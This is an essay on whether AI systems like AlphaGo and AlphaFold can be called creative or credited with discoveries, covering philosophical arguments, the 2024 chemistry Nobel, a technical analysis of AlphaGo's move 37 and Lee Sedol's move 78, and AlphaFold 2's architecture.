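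Part of this taste may itself be search. Hassabis says that a good hypothesis splits the remaining possibilities roughly in two, so that a scientist learns something whichever way the experiment turns out. In information theory, an experiment with two equally likely outcomes yields one bit of information, while one with an outcome that is 99 per cent certain yields only about 0.08 bits on average. A program could rank experiments by this measure if someone had listed the possibilities and estimated their chances. It could not use the measure to work out which possibilities mattered, or to find one that nobody had thought of.

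Hassabis describes research of this kind as effectively a search process. He also says that intuition is not magic and that an AI system could probably model it, so he does not treat invention as something only people can do. But he claims that a simple search on top of a trained model won't be enough, and that nobody yet knows what else is needed.

Choosing a problem is probably the easier part. Hassabis first heard about the protein-folding problem from a friend when he was a student at Cambridge, and he later chose it because a solution would open up new branches of research. AlphaFold could not have made that choice, but making it did not require a new concept. A machine might learn to choose problems this well long before it could invent a game like Go.

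## The view that the creativity belongs to the people involved

Hassabis chose protein folding because he knew how valuable a solution would be. Other people at DeepMind designed AlphaFold, structural biologists measured the protein shapes it learned from, and other biologists worked out how to use its predictions. Someone who credits all of them may doubt that any creativity is left to attribute to the program. People reach this view through separate arguments, each of which needs its own reply. Some ask what a creator has to be like, some ask where the program got its abilities, and some look at how scientists make discoveries.

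### Intending, judging and caring

In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, the philosophers Stokes and Paul describe an up-and-coming artist who makes pictures on request, such as a calm still life in ethereal blue, and then reveal that the artist is a computer program. The pictures have not changed, but many readers no longer want to call their maker creative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example without a computer. A walker finds a captivating arrangement of stones on a beach and calls it creative. If she learns that wind and waves moved the stones there, she can still enjoy the pattern, but she has to stop calling it creative. In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes conclude that something is creative only if it came about in the right way. They think the right way involves agency, because "creative" is a term of praise and people don't praise anyone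 for something that merely happened.

In *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, Alice Helliwell sets out an argument against machine creativity. The argument is that creativity requires agency, agency is the capacity to act intentionally, and intentional action requires mental states, so if machines have no mental states, they cannot be creative. Helliwell doubts that the conclusion follows so directly.

Brainard explains in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* that something can be non-accidental without being intentional. A houseplant, for example, doesn't grow towards the window by accident, but it doesn't do so intentionally either. So the fact that AlphaGo chose move 37 over the alternatives isn't enough to show that it made the move intentionally. A defender of the agency condition can therefore accept Sutton's account of variation and selection, which shows that AlphaGo's process was not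 random.

Brainard then adds a condition of her own, that a creator must be curious, meaning motivated to gain knowledge or understanding. She compares two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows a plan from a library book to the letter, while the other starts with a vague idea and works out the rest as she goes, partly to see what she can make. Brainard thinks only the second is creative, because only she is curious. A program may learn a great deal, but it doesn't matter to the program whether it does. Her scientific example is AlphaFold, which she credits with a tremendous breakthrough but calls uncurious.

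AlphaGo is a slightly harder case because its search gives extra weight to moves it has rarely tried, which looks a little like curiosity. But it examines those moves only because one of them might win, whereas a curious person will explore for no particular reason.

Sean Dorrance Kelly, a philosopher at Harvard, sets a more demanding standard for creativity in MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (2019). His example is the composer Arnold Schoenberg, who changed what people understand music to be and whose audience rioted at a concert he conducted in Vienna in 1913. Kelly says Schoenberg counts as a great innovator because listeners could find in his work a vision of what the world should be. Schoenberg need not have had this vision consciously, but listeners must be able to interpret the music that way. Kelly thinks they cannot do so once they know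 that an algorithm produced it.

Kelly accepts that AlphaGo is creative "in some important sense", but he calls Go a "toy domain" because a strategy is good if and only if it wins, and nobody can change that standard by playing well. His example from science is special relativity. George FitzGerald, Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had written down its equations before Einstein, but in Kelly's account Einstein is remembered as the discoverer because he understood what the equations meant and could convey it to others. A machine that printed the same equations without that understanding would at best be in Lorentz's position. However, physicists still call the central equations the Lorentz transformations, so they credit the result as well as the understanding.

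### Accidents and evolution

In 1928 Alexander Fleming came back from a holiday to find that mould had got into one of his dishes and that the bacteria near it were dying. He had not intended to grow the mould, yet penicillin was one of the great discoveries of medicine. Berys Gaut, who proposed the agency condition, answers that serendipity involves using chance skilfully, so Fleming earned his credit by recognising the significance of what he saw in the dish. Helliwell takes up this answer, along with the rest of Gaut's theory, in *Can AI create with flair*.

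This is a good answer, but it changes the requirement from intending a result to judging it. AlphaGo judged move 37 better than the commentators did. It did not care about the result, however, so the agency condition has to depend on caring.

Caring is a weaker basis for this view than it seems. Brainard thinks that a creative achievement must disclose what its maker stands for, but *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit* argues that human creative achievements can be effortless, involuntary and independent of the person's values. A composer who wakes up with a melody did not choose it or work for it, and it may reveal nothing about what she stands for, but people still praise her for it. The paper still attributes the merit to a spontaneous kind of agency, so it loosens Brainard's condition without showing that machines could meet it.

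Biological evolution is a more radical counterexample. In 1941 the Swiss engineer Georges de Mestral noticed how burrs clung to his trousers and his dog, and about eight years later he had made Velcro. *Creativity Without Agency* (Currie and Turner, 2023) uses him to illustrate the standard philosophical view, which requires a creative product to be original, useful and made on purpose. On that view de Mestral was creative and evolution was not, even though he imitated hooks that evolution had already produced.

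Currie and Turner find a biological counterpart for each of Boden's three kinds of creativity. Sexual reproduction combines the genes of two parents. Natural selection explores the variants that mutation supplies, and the better-adapted ones spread. The change from single-celled to many-celled life was a transformation, because it allowed much larger bodies and specialised cells. Such transformations are rare in evolution, but Currie and Turner point out that they may be rare among people too, depending on how strict the standard is. They argue that one can call evolution creative by giving up the link between creativity and praise, while keeping nearly everything else that people value in creativity.

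The problem is greater for anyone who wants the word "creativity" to settle who deserves credit. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) try to keep the link between creativity and intention without making intention a requirement. They argue that people call something creative when they infer that it can produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and not at random. An announced intention is good evidence of this ability because it makes a fluke unlikely, and a long record is good evidence too. On this account, people would call a black box creative if it kept producing masterpieces, even if it could explain nothing, but they would not say the same of a machine that painted one fine picture and then broke down.

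On this account, AlphaGo qualifies because it surprised professionals with good moves in many games, while a person who knocks paint onto a canvas does not. The account fits less well with how people talk. Pearson and colleagues show that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017, but they admit that some of the writers may be denying that such AI exists. They also cite a survey by Caterina Moruzzi in which people rated artificial agents lower than humans for both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to rise and fall together.

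Another response is to redefine agency. In *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, Zeng (2026) treats a machine's intention as goal-directed action that takes account of its consequences, and allows people to supply the goal. AlphaGo's search comes close to meeting this definition. But a new definition alone will not persuade anyone who thinks intention requires a mind.

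Brainard accepts that programs produce new and valuable things, and denies them only the richer sort of creativity that people value in one another. For science, it matters more whether a lack of curiosity limits what a program can find. It probably does in cases like Fleming's. He was studying bacteria, and a program whose only goal was to measure how they grew might have discarded the contaminated dish. A lack of curiosity did not limit AlphaGo, because in Go there was nothing to notice outside the goal of winning.

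### From Lovelace to Kaplan and Domingos

The second argument is much older. In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would have taken its instructions from punched cards, but he never managed to build it. In notes on the design, Ada Lovelace warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers: "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything." She wrote that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Stokes and Paul take her to mean that nobody can get more out of a program than its programmer has put into it. If that is right, anything creative in the output was already in the programmer's instructions.

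Alan Turing replied to the objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He took one version of it to be that a machine can never take us by surprise, and said that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He expected critics to attribute the surprise to a creative act in his own mind, and answered that people need the same act to be surprised by a person or a book.

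Surprise of this kind doesn't prove much, since the answer to a long multiplication can surprise someone who hasn't worked it out. Turing's remarks on learning are stronger. He proposed machines that would learn like children, and he expected their teachers to know very little about what happened inside the machines. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed a teacher planted.

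The argument returned in the week of the Seoul match, when the Daily Herald's *What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine creativity* quoted two computer scientists on move 37. Jerry Kaplan said AlphaGo's actions resulted from "the clever programming that has been done to build it". He placed the match in a long history of overhyped demonstrations, along with the victories of IBM's Deep Blue at chess and IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Pedro Domingos compared AlphaGo to the chess champion Bobby Fischer, whose early moves could look foolish until later in the game, and asked, "If that's not creative, then what is?" He thinks human creativity is also a massive search, carried out in the brain, and that people are wrong to see it as magic.

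Kaplan's description suits Deep Blue better than AlphaGo. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) explains that human experts wrote the rules Deep Blue used to evaluate positions, and that it took opening moves from a database. AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions largely by playing against itself. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* observes that a person cannot practise this way, because a player would have to split into two independent minds.

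Domingos also said there was nothing fundamentally new in AlphaGo's machine learning. He meant this as a criticism of AlphaGo, but it counts against Kaplan too. Scientific American likewise credited the 20-person team with superb software engineering but found no genuinely novel insights in the algorithms. If all the creativity lay in the programming, we would expect the program to be at least as original as the move, but these observers thought the move was more original. Kaplan could reply that combining familiar techniques is itself creative, which is true and is what Boden means by combinational creativity, but that would show only that the engineers were creative in building AlphaGo, not that they created move 37.

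AlphaGo's developers did not foresee the move. Silver told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that it had surprised "us, its makers". No one on the team could have beaten Lee Sedol, either. Pearson and colleagues conclude more generally that programmers cannot have intended results they had no way of foreseeing.

Unpredictability alone is not enough to give the machine the credit. The person who builds a roulette wheel can't foresee where the ball will land, but nobody credits the wheel for the result. AlphaGo is different because its engineers had reason to expect strong moves, without knowing which ones. They intended AlphaGo to win and deserve credit for building a program that could, but none of them intended a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Similarly, a Go teacher can take pride in a pupil's strength without claiming the pupil's moves.

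Part of Lovelace's objection still holds. The psychologist Gary Marcus, whose criticism Canaan and colleagues summarise, points out that even the versions of AlphaGo that learned without human games relied on human knowledge. People supplied the rules and the idea of tree search, neither of which the program could have learned. People therefore determined how AlphaGo searched for a move, though they did not choose the move itself.

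Another problem with the argument from origins is that, taken alone, it would deny credit to the engineers too. Programmers owe their abilities to teachers, books and earlier programmers, so if credit passes from AlphaGo to its engineers, it should also pass from the engineers to their teachers. Kaplan could reply that engineers have intentions and AlphaGo has none, but he would then be relying on the agency condition, and the argument from origins would add little to it.

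### Machines as instruments

The third argument is about science more than minds. James O'Donnell made it in MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), after Anthropic announced that a team of Claude agents had made a first discovery in molecular biology and some biologists objected. O'Donnell complains that AI companies insist their systems make discoveries themselves, rather than presenting them as tools for scientists, like microscopes or supercomputers. In practice, new knowledge tends to come from people working together with a growing collection of tools.

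According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of the article, O'Donnell regards narrowing a long list of candidates to a few worth exploring as legitimate scientific work, and thinks it notable that a general-purpose chatbot can do it. But asking whether Claude itself made a discovery allows only two answers, "breakthrough or bust", so useful work that falls between them gets either too much credit or none.

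Kelly classes an AI that helps find a drug with microscopes, telescopes and calculators. The poet and programmer Allison Parrish, whom Brainard quotes, writes code that produces poems and publishes them under her own name alone. She compares the code to Jackson Pollock's paint can, which she says does not share authorship of his paintings.

Many people share the instinct to credit the humans involved. In survey answers reported by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, participants overwhelmingly called artificial systems "tools" when explaining how they had judged them. Their answers also showed a reluctance to give up control to machines during creative work, so some may have been describing what they wanted machines to be.

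The usual reply is that machines now do too many of the steps. Microscopes and paint cans make no choices, but AlphaGo proposed moves, compared them and picked one. Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer, placed its stones on the board in Seoul, and nobody credits him with move 37. *Quo Vadis?*, an article on scientific discovery, argues that AI has developed from a set of narrow tools into a significant participant in research. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, regards the molecular biology result as a major advance because the AI produced it mostly on its own.

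Counting steps is a poor way to measure credit, however. A DNA sequencer does nearly all the work of reading a genome, but it is plainly an instrument. Credit should depend on whether the machine does the steps that need judgement, such as deciding which result is worth following up and working out what it means. Lucas Harrington, a biologist who criticised Anthropic's announcement, says that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is what the cluster does. If he is right, a machine could do most of the work on a project and still leave the discovery to people. A machine that also worked out what the cluster does would be much harder to call an instrument.

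O'Donnell's point about collaboration is well founded, but it does not show that AI is only an instrument. If discoveries come from groups, no single scientist makes one alone either, and the members of a group can contribute in very different ways. Whether a program is a contributor or part of the equipment depends on what it does in the group's work.

### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry

In awarding the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences treated Hassabis and Jumper as the discoverers and AlphaFold as something they had made. The two shared half of the prize "for protein structure prediction". The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design", which means devising proteins that do not exist in nature. The citation does not mention AlphaFold, and its only reference to computing is the word "computational"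 in Baker's half. The Academy's announcement did name AlphaFold 2, as an AI model that Hassabis and Jumper had developed.

This is weak evidence that the Academy holds the third view, because the rules of the prize would have produced much the same result whatever it thought of machines. At most three people can share a Nobel Prize in a science. The 2021 paper describing AlphaFold 2 had 34 authors, and 32 of them received no part of the prize. Neither did the biologists who had measured the structures it learned from. Nobody concludes from this that these people contributed nothing creative.

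In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a graduate student, noticed the signal that led to the discovery of pulsars. The 1974 Nobel Prize in Physics went to her supervisor, Antony Hewish, and not to her. An article from LexisNexis cites the justification that Hewish had designed the telescope and directed the research, and raises the question of how a committee should treat an AI in Bell Burnell's place. She had all the agency, curiosity and understanding anyone could require, yet she received no share of the prize. Nobel committees have sometimes rewarded the person in charge, so a machine's absence from a citation is weak evidence that it did nothing creative.

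The wording of the award is a better guide to what the Academy thought the achievement was. Perutz and Kendrew won their prize for two structures. AlphaFold has predicted about 200 million, and nobody has won a prize for any one of them. The Academy rewarded people for creating the ability to predict structures, and treated the individual structures as products of that ability.

*Introductory Notes* (Manyika, 2026) reports that the physics prize that year went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for pioneering work on artificial neural networks. AlphaFold depends on such networks, but the Academy did not treat Hassabis and Jumper's achievement as belonging to Hopfield and Hinton.

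The Korean Go Association made the opposite choice by ranking AlphaGo rather than its engineers. A Go rank recognises how well someone plays, and the engineers had not played the match in Seoul.

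## How new and how good move 37 was

Move 37 became famous as a discovery in its own right, so it should have been both new and good. In March 2016 nobody could properly check how good it was, because AlphaGo was itself the best available judge of a Go position. Since then, Fan Hui has studied the data AlphaGo recorded during the match, and players have gone through the game with stronger programs. Those programs rate move 37 as very good, but not as the turning point of the game.

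### How AlphaGo chose a move

Dean explains how DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy network, which suggests moves, and its value network, which estimates who will win. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong players on an online Go server. It predicted them well but played poorly, and without search it won only 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that rarely beat the strongest amateurs. DeepMind then had the network play more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, and after each game made the moves it had chosen more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. The self-play version won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi.

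The self-play version then played another 30 million games. DeepMind took one position from each game and trained the value network to predict the winner. AlphaGo therefore learned to evaluate positions from its own games, although the policy that played them was first trained to copy people.

During a match, AlphaGo took its candidate moves from the imitation version, although the self-play version was the stronger player. The search therefore started from an estimate of what a person would play, and the value network, which had learned from self-play, helped evaluate where each move led. AlphaGo could play a move that few people would if the value network rated the resulting positions highly.

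Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, give the rule that decides which move the search tries next. Each time the search reaches a position, it follows the move with the highest total:

Q + 5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average of the search's estimates for the move so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network gives it. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, and n is the number of times it has tried this move there. The constant 5 controls how much the search explores. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

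Suppose the search has visited a position 10,000 times, so that √N is 100. It has spent 6,000 of those visits on a favoured move with a prior of 0.3, whose bonus is 5 × 0.3 × 100 / 6,001, or about 0.025. Another move has a prior of 0.0001, and the search has never tried it. Its bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1, or 0.05. If the game is even, so that Q is 0 for both moves, the search will try the unlikely one next.

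That single visit halves the unlikely move's bonus, and after 99 visits the bonus is around 0.0005, so the prior hardly matters. If the first estimate is bad, say −0.05, the move's total falls below the favourite's and the search returns to the favourite. But suppose the estimates settle at 0.04, meaning a chance of winning two percentage points higher. The favourite's bonus rises slowly as N grows, but it is still only about 0.032 after 6,000 more visits. If we ignore the other moves, all of those visits go to the unlikely move, which then overtakes the favourite. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, so it plays the unlikely one.

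This works only if the search runs for long enough. If the favourite always takes 60 per cent of the visits, the search does not try the untried move until the position has had about 5,000 visits, when the move's bonus catches up. AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions a second, enough to pass 5,000 visits quickly. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) gives a much higher figure, 200 million a second, for the chess computer Deep Blue.

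The example shows how the rule works, but it does not reconstruct the search behind move 37. The rule comes from a paper on the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and DeepMind improved both networks before the match in Seoul.

### What "one in ten thousand" measures

Google announced after the match that move 37 "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". As Dean explains, this number came from the imitation policy and is the move's prior, P in the formula. The network estimated that about one in 10,000 strong players facing that position would have played there.

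The one-in-ten-thousand figure for move 37 is the imitation policy's estimate of how likely a human was to play it. The probability that AlphaGo itself would play the move could have been high once the search had run. The figure also doesn't measure the move's quality, because the policy learned what people played and not whether it worked. Those people were players on an online server, so the figure is only a rough guide to what Lee Sedol or another top professional would have done.

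A prior this low is less unusual than it sounds. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty. Suppose that twenty sensible moves shared 99 per cent of the probability. The other 305 would then average about 1 in 30,000 each. Most of the empty points would have a lower prior than move 37, and nearly all of them would be terrible places to play. A random move could also surprise a Go professional, so AlphaGo's achievement was to find a move worth playing among the hundreds that people would hardly ever consider.

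People also play moves of this sort more often than the figure suggests, because many such moves can be available on a single turn. In the same example, a person has a 1 per cent chance of playing one of the 305 unlikely moves on any turn. Someone who makes a hundred moves in a game would therefore play about one of them on average, usually by mistake.

### How new the idea was

The professionals watching did not expect move 37. Michael Redmond, commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming somebody had entered the wrong point. In a later review for the American Go E-Journal, he said the shoulder hit "really took me by surprise" and that he was pretty sure it had surprised Lee too.

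However, a move can surprise the players of one period without being new to the game. Fairbairn, in *alphago self-analysis by fan hui*, a discussion on a Go forum, points out that players in the 1930s had already tried many of the moves now associated with AI. A movement called Shin Fuseki, or "new opening", broke with the conventions of that decade. One of Fairbairn's examples is an attachment, a stone placed directly against an opponent's stone, which the professional Chang Hao had learned to regard as a makeshift or as a move for handicap games. Hashimoto Utaro introduced it in the 1930s and played it often, and it appears in more than 1,000 games in one database.

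Fairbairn's example is a different move, but Fan Hui made a similar point about move 37 itself. In a passage that Plaat quotes, he recalled an old Chinese saying that beginners play the corners, average players the sides, and masters control the centre. He thought modern competition had produced nearly the opposite, with most players concentrating on the corners and sides. Move 37 gave up territory on the side in return for influence over the centre. The principle was old, but its use seemed new on the fifth line, in a position where the players of 2016 believed it gave up too much.

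Fan Hui also explained that the move gave up less than it seemed to. It helped White make territory on the right, but White was already strong there, so Black could not have gained much by invading. Together with Black's stones along the lower side, the new stone created possibilities across the middle of the board.

### What Fan Hui found in the data

DeepMind published detailed commentaries on the match in September 2016. Garlock (2016) reports in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* that Fan Hui wrote them with two top professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, and that they include AlphaGo's assessments during play.

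Fan Hui examined the data for game two and found that a few moves before move 37, AlphaGo's search did not yet include the shoulder hit and predicted a move elsewhere. AlphaGo found the shoulder hit only after Lee played move 36, and then rated it above the move it had predicted. The data also showed that a human player would hardly consider the shoulder hit.

The selection rule explains this sequence. N counts visits to one position. While that position is still several moves in the future, the search divides its time among many possible continuations and visits each relatively few times, so a move with a tiny prior will probably get no visits. Once the position is on the board, every simulation starts from it, so N rises quickly, and so do the bonuses of moves with few or no visits.

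AlphaGo chose the move by comparing estimates, not by carrying out a plan prepared several moves earlier. Nor had it simply recalled the move from human games, because what it had learned from those games made the move look so unlikely. Fan Hui wrote that AlphaGo "boldly" chose the shoulder hit, but nothing in the formula it used to choose moves corresponds to the courage a person needs to risk looking foolish if such a move fails.

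The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) infers that the high estimate of the move came from AlphaGo's value network, which had learned through self-play, because the policy behind its fast simulated games had learned from human play. If AlphaGo's practice games had never led to positions of that kind, it might not have learned to rate them highly. A second AlphaGo, trained by the same method but with different random choices, could therefore have played a different move.

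The worked example also casts doubt on the post's inference that move 37 needed a very high value to overcome its low prior. The prior has less influence as a search gets longer, so an advantage of two percentage points can eventually be enough. AlphaGo's choice shows that it rated move 37 above the alternatives, but not that the difference was large.

Hassabis correctly credits the tree search with finding move 37, which the imitation policy would not have picked, but the value network also had to rate it highly. If the value network had shared human players' biases, a longer search would mostly have reproduced them.

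### What stronger programs make of the move

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself and is now much stronger than any human player. Its main developer has said that a recent version of its network gives move 37 a prior probability of about 25 per cent before any search. That is about 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure.

AlphaGo's prior predicted what people would play, while KataGo's network learned from its own games, so the gap does not mean that AlphaGo underestimated the move by that much. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) explains that networks like KataGo's indirectly learn to predict the outcome of their own tree search. When the search repeatedly favors a certain kind of move, training makes the network more likely to suggest it. AlphaGo had to search for move 37, but KataGo's network proposes it almost at once. KataGo's developer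 calls the move an "intuitive" option for the network rather than one that only a deep search would discover.

Search often changes even a strong network's first choice of move. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen ran KataGo on all 212 positions of game two and counted how often its choice after a long search matched the network's first suggestion. With the strongest network they tested, the two matched in 123 positions, or 58 per cent. The same network's rate was slightly higher in three other games, between 61 and 64 per cent, but those games had only 188 to 325 positions each, so the difference could easily be due to chance. It was not unusual for AlphaGo to play a move that was not its policy network's first choice, since the search exists to find such moves.

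KataGo's developer says that stronger programs' evaluation of the position hardly changes at move 37 or over the next few moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about as good. AI Sensei reports that the 2019 version of KataGo would have exchanged one other pair of moves first and then played where AlphaGo did. By these programs' evaluations, move 37 was one of the best moves available, but AlphaGo did not need it to stay in the game.

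A flat evaluation is easy to misread. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen define the effect of a move as the change in the estimated final score:

effect = estimated score after the move − estimated score before it

If a program could judge every position perfectly, its estimate of a player's chances before a move would already be based on the best move available. Even a brilliant move could not raise those estimated chances. The best move would leave them unchanged, and any other move would leave them unchanged or lower them. The small change at move 37 is therefore what we would expect from an excellent move. The evidence that it did not decide the game is that other moves were about as good.

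*AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) reports Lee's statement at the press conference that he had not felt ahead at any point in the game. This suggests that he did not see move 37 as the point where he lost a lead, which conflicts with some well-known accounts. Plaat, for example, writes that the move "changed the course of the game". Hassabis said that AlphaGo had been confident from about the middle of the game, when professionals still could not tell who was winning.

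The blog post *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* also concluded that the move "did not win the game", and cited an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. AlphaGo reportedly evaluated itself as steadily ahead later in the game. The post asked who, other than AlphaGo, could be consulted about the disagreement. Players can now analyze the game with KataGo and other independent programs, which is a good reason to trust those programs' evaluation of move 37 over the 2016 commentary.

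The same post suggests that the move hurt Lee more than his position. He spent more than twelve minutes on his reply, and in the last quarter of the game he seemed to stumble because he had only a minute for each move. The post compares this with Garry Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue in 1997, when Kasparov played about 200 rating points below his usual level. The shock plausibly contributed to Lee's loss, although one game cannot establish that. If it did, a bad move that looked equally strange might have had some of the same effect.

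Comments by KataGo's developer about the program also help explain what was difficult about the move. The sequences that could follow it are fairly obvious, so a player does not have to calculate very far. Judging whether the resulting shapes will be useful fifty or a hundred moves later is the hard part, and Go programs are extremely good at it. The developer thinks that they differ from top professionals only in degree, much as professionals find moves that strong amateurs would not consider.

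### Lee's move 78

Lee's famous move in game four is a good comparison for move 37. Google gave both moves a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and each was played by the winner of the game. AlphaGo, playing Black, was ahead by roughly ten points when Lee placed a stone between two of its stones, a move called a wedge. Hassabis reports that AlphaGo went wrong with its next move, and Lee took control of the game.

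Analysis with later programs shows that Lee Sedol's wedge, move 78, should not have worked. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after it and needed only to answer correctly. Moves 37 and 78 were equally improbable, and each was played by the winner of its game, but only move 37 holds up against the best reply.

The low prior helps explain why AlphaGo was unprepared. Uberdude, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a post on a Go forum, notes that AlphaGo would have examined the wedge very little before Lee played it. The selection rule supports this. Suppose the search had visited the position in which Lee could play the wedge 400 times before it arose in the game. The wedge's bonus would be 5 × 0.0001 × 20, or 0.01. A likelier reply with a prior of 0.3 and 240 visits would still have a bonus of about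 0.12. Unless the likelier replies looked clearly bad for Lee, the search would not have tried the wedge.

But once the wedge was on the board, AlphaGo could search from there, and it still chose a bad reply. A lack of preparation can't fully explain this, so AlphaGo must also have misjudged the positions that followed. KataGo's developer says that even today's programs are weakest in sharp tactical fights, where only one exact sequence works. Professionals can still occasionally outcalculate them there. Move 78 created this kind of fight, whereas move 37 called for broad judgement, at which programs excel.

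DW reports that Lee came away from the game thinking that AlphaGo responded badly to unexpected moves and had more difficulty when it played Black. The first conclusion fits what happened after the wedge, but the second is doubtful because AlphaGo had also played Black in game two.

Move 78 could be unsound and still be a good choice for Lee. He was well behind, and correct moves would probably have led to a narrow defeat. When a player is losing, a move that fails against perfect play can be the best practical choice if the opponent is likely to answer it badly. If value means effectiveness towards an end, Lee's move was valuable because it won the game. Scientists cannot succeed in this way, because no opponent's mistake can make a clever but false hypothesis about a protein true.

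### What surprise shows about quality

A move can surprise experts because the player has a different goal from the one they assume. AlphaGo often played slack moves late in a game, giving up points for no apparent reason. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen recount that people first took these for errors, then realised that AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Once it was safely ahead, a move that gave away two points could be as good as one that kept them. These moves contained no deep idea about Go, although at first they looked as mysterious as move 37.

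Good moves can also be unsurprising, like the standard corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered. Nobody thought those moves creative, because everyone already knew them. AlphaGo Zero's choice of them was independent evidence that they were good, because it was trained without human games. It was also far stronger than the program Lee had faced. Go Magic reports that it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that had beaten top professionals in sixty online games without a loss.

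Independent agreement also supports some of AlphaGo's stranger choices. *O Meien on AlphaGo*, another forum discussion, describes an early move that fascinated the professional O Meien because people are usually reluctant to approach a corner where the opponent can attack so easily. A program that had learned only by self-play, without copying people or AlphaGo, agreed with the move. Its agreement is better evidence for the move than O's fascination.

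Moves also become less surprising over time. In a review of one of AlphaGo Zero's games for the American Go E-Journal, Redmond observed that its openings had become quite popular with some young professionals. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen say that human play has become a blend of human and AI styles. A network trained to imitate today's games might well give a fifth-line shoulder hit a much higher prior probability than AlphaGo's did, even though the move would be as good as before.

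Experts who are surprised by a move can reasonably conclude that their expectations might be wrong, but they need a separate test to find out whether they are. Winning the game was a weak test of move 37, because AlphaGo made more than a hundred moves and could have won despite a poor one. Lee's wedge shows how misleading a game's result can be. The later analysis is a much better test, and it supports the move. Professionals had undervalued this kind of shoulder hit, though correcting that error helped AlphaGo less in that game than the move's fame suggests.

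A single move that people singled out afterwards because it was so striking can't show how often AlphaGo found good moves that they would have missed. A run of such moves is more informative, and Go players now look for such runs to catch cheats. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen note that online players arouse suspicion when they repeatedly choose moves that look wrong to people but prove correct when checked with a strong program. A person might find one such move by luck, but is unlikely to find several in a single game. Google DeepMind (2017) wrote a year after the match that AlphaGo's greatest strength was not any one move. The professionals it quotes were impressed by the whole style of play, and Zhou Ruiyang said that everyone was now trying to play in ways that nobody had tried before.

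## What AlphaFold found and what it left unexplained

Biologists routinely use AlphaFold 2's predictions, but no single prediction is as famous as move 37. AlphaFold does not explain its predictions, so a biologist can learn a protein's shape from it without learning why the protein takes that shape. Whether AlphaFold made discoveries depends partly on how much the missing explanation matters and partly on what the network learned in training.

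### From a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for a protein's relatives, which are proteins with similar sequences, many from other species. It lines up their sequences in a table with one row for each relative and one column for each position in the chain. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, used several databases, one of which covers more than two billion sequences. AlphaFold can also use the measured structures of up to four relatives as templates.

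The table contains clues about which parts of the folded chain touch. For example, a positively charged amino acid may sit against a negatively charged one and help hold the protein together. A mutation that reverses one charge then weakens the protein, unless a second mutation reverses the other. Over millions of years, the two columns therefore tend to change together, even if they are far apart in the sequence. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reports that about 98 per cent of such linked pairs are close together in space. Biologists knew of this clue before AlphaFold, which relies on it heavily. AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when the table has fewer than about 30 sequences, but sequences beyond about 100 add little.

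The main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on this table and a second one with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain. Each of its 48 blocks uses the table of relatives to revise the table of pairs, and uses the table of pairs to adjust how it processes the relatives. The distances between amino acids also have to be consistent with each other. If amino acid A is 4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 from C, then A cannot be more than 9 from C. Jumper and colleagues therefore built the network to work on triangles, using the entries for A–B and B–C to revise the entry for A–C. The entries are learned numbers, not distances, but revising them this way helps them describe a shape that could exist.

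The last part of the network turns the table of pairs into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point and facing the same way, and then moves and turns them into place. Real chains stay joined, but the network can break the chain during this step, which makes it easier to adjust a piece in the middle without disturbing everything attached to it. AlphaFold then feeds the result back into the network, for four passes in all. Finally, a conventional physics program repairs the joints and removes impossible contacts, but doesn't make the structure more accurate.

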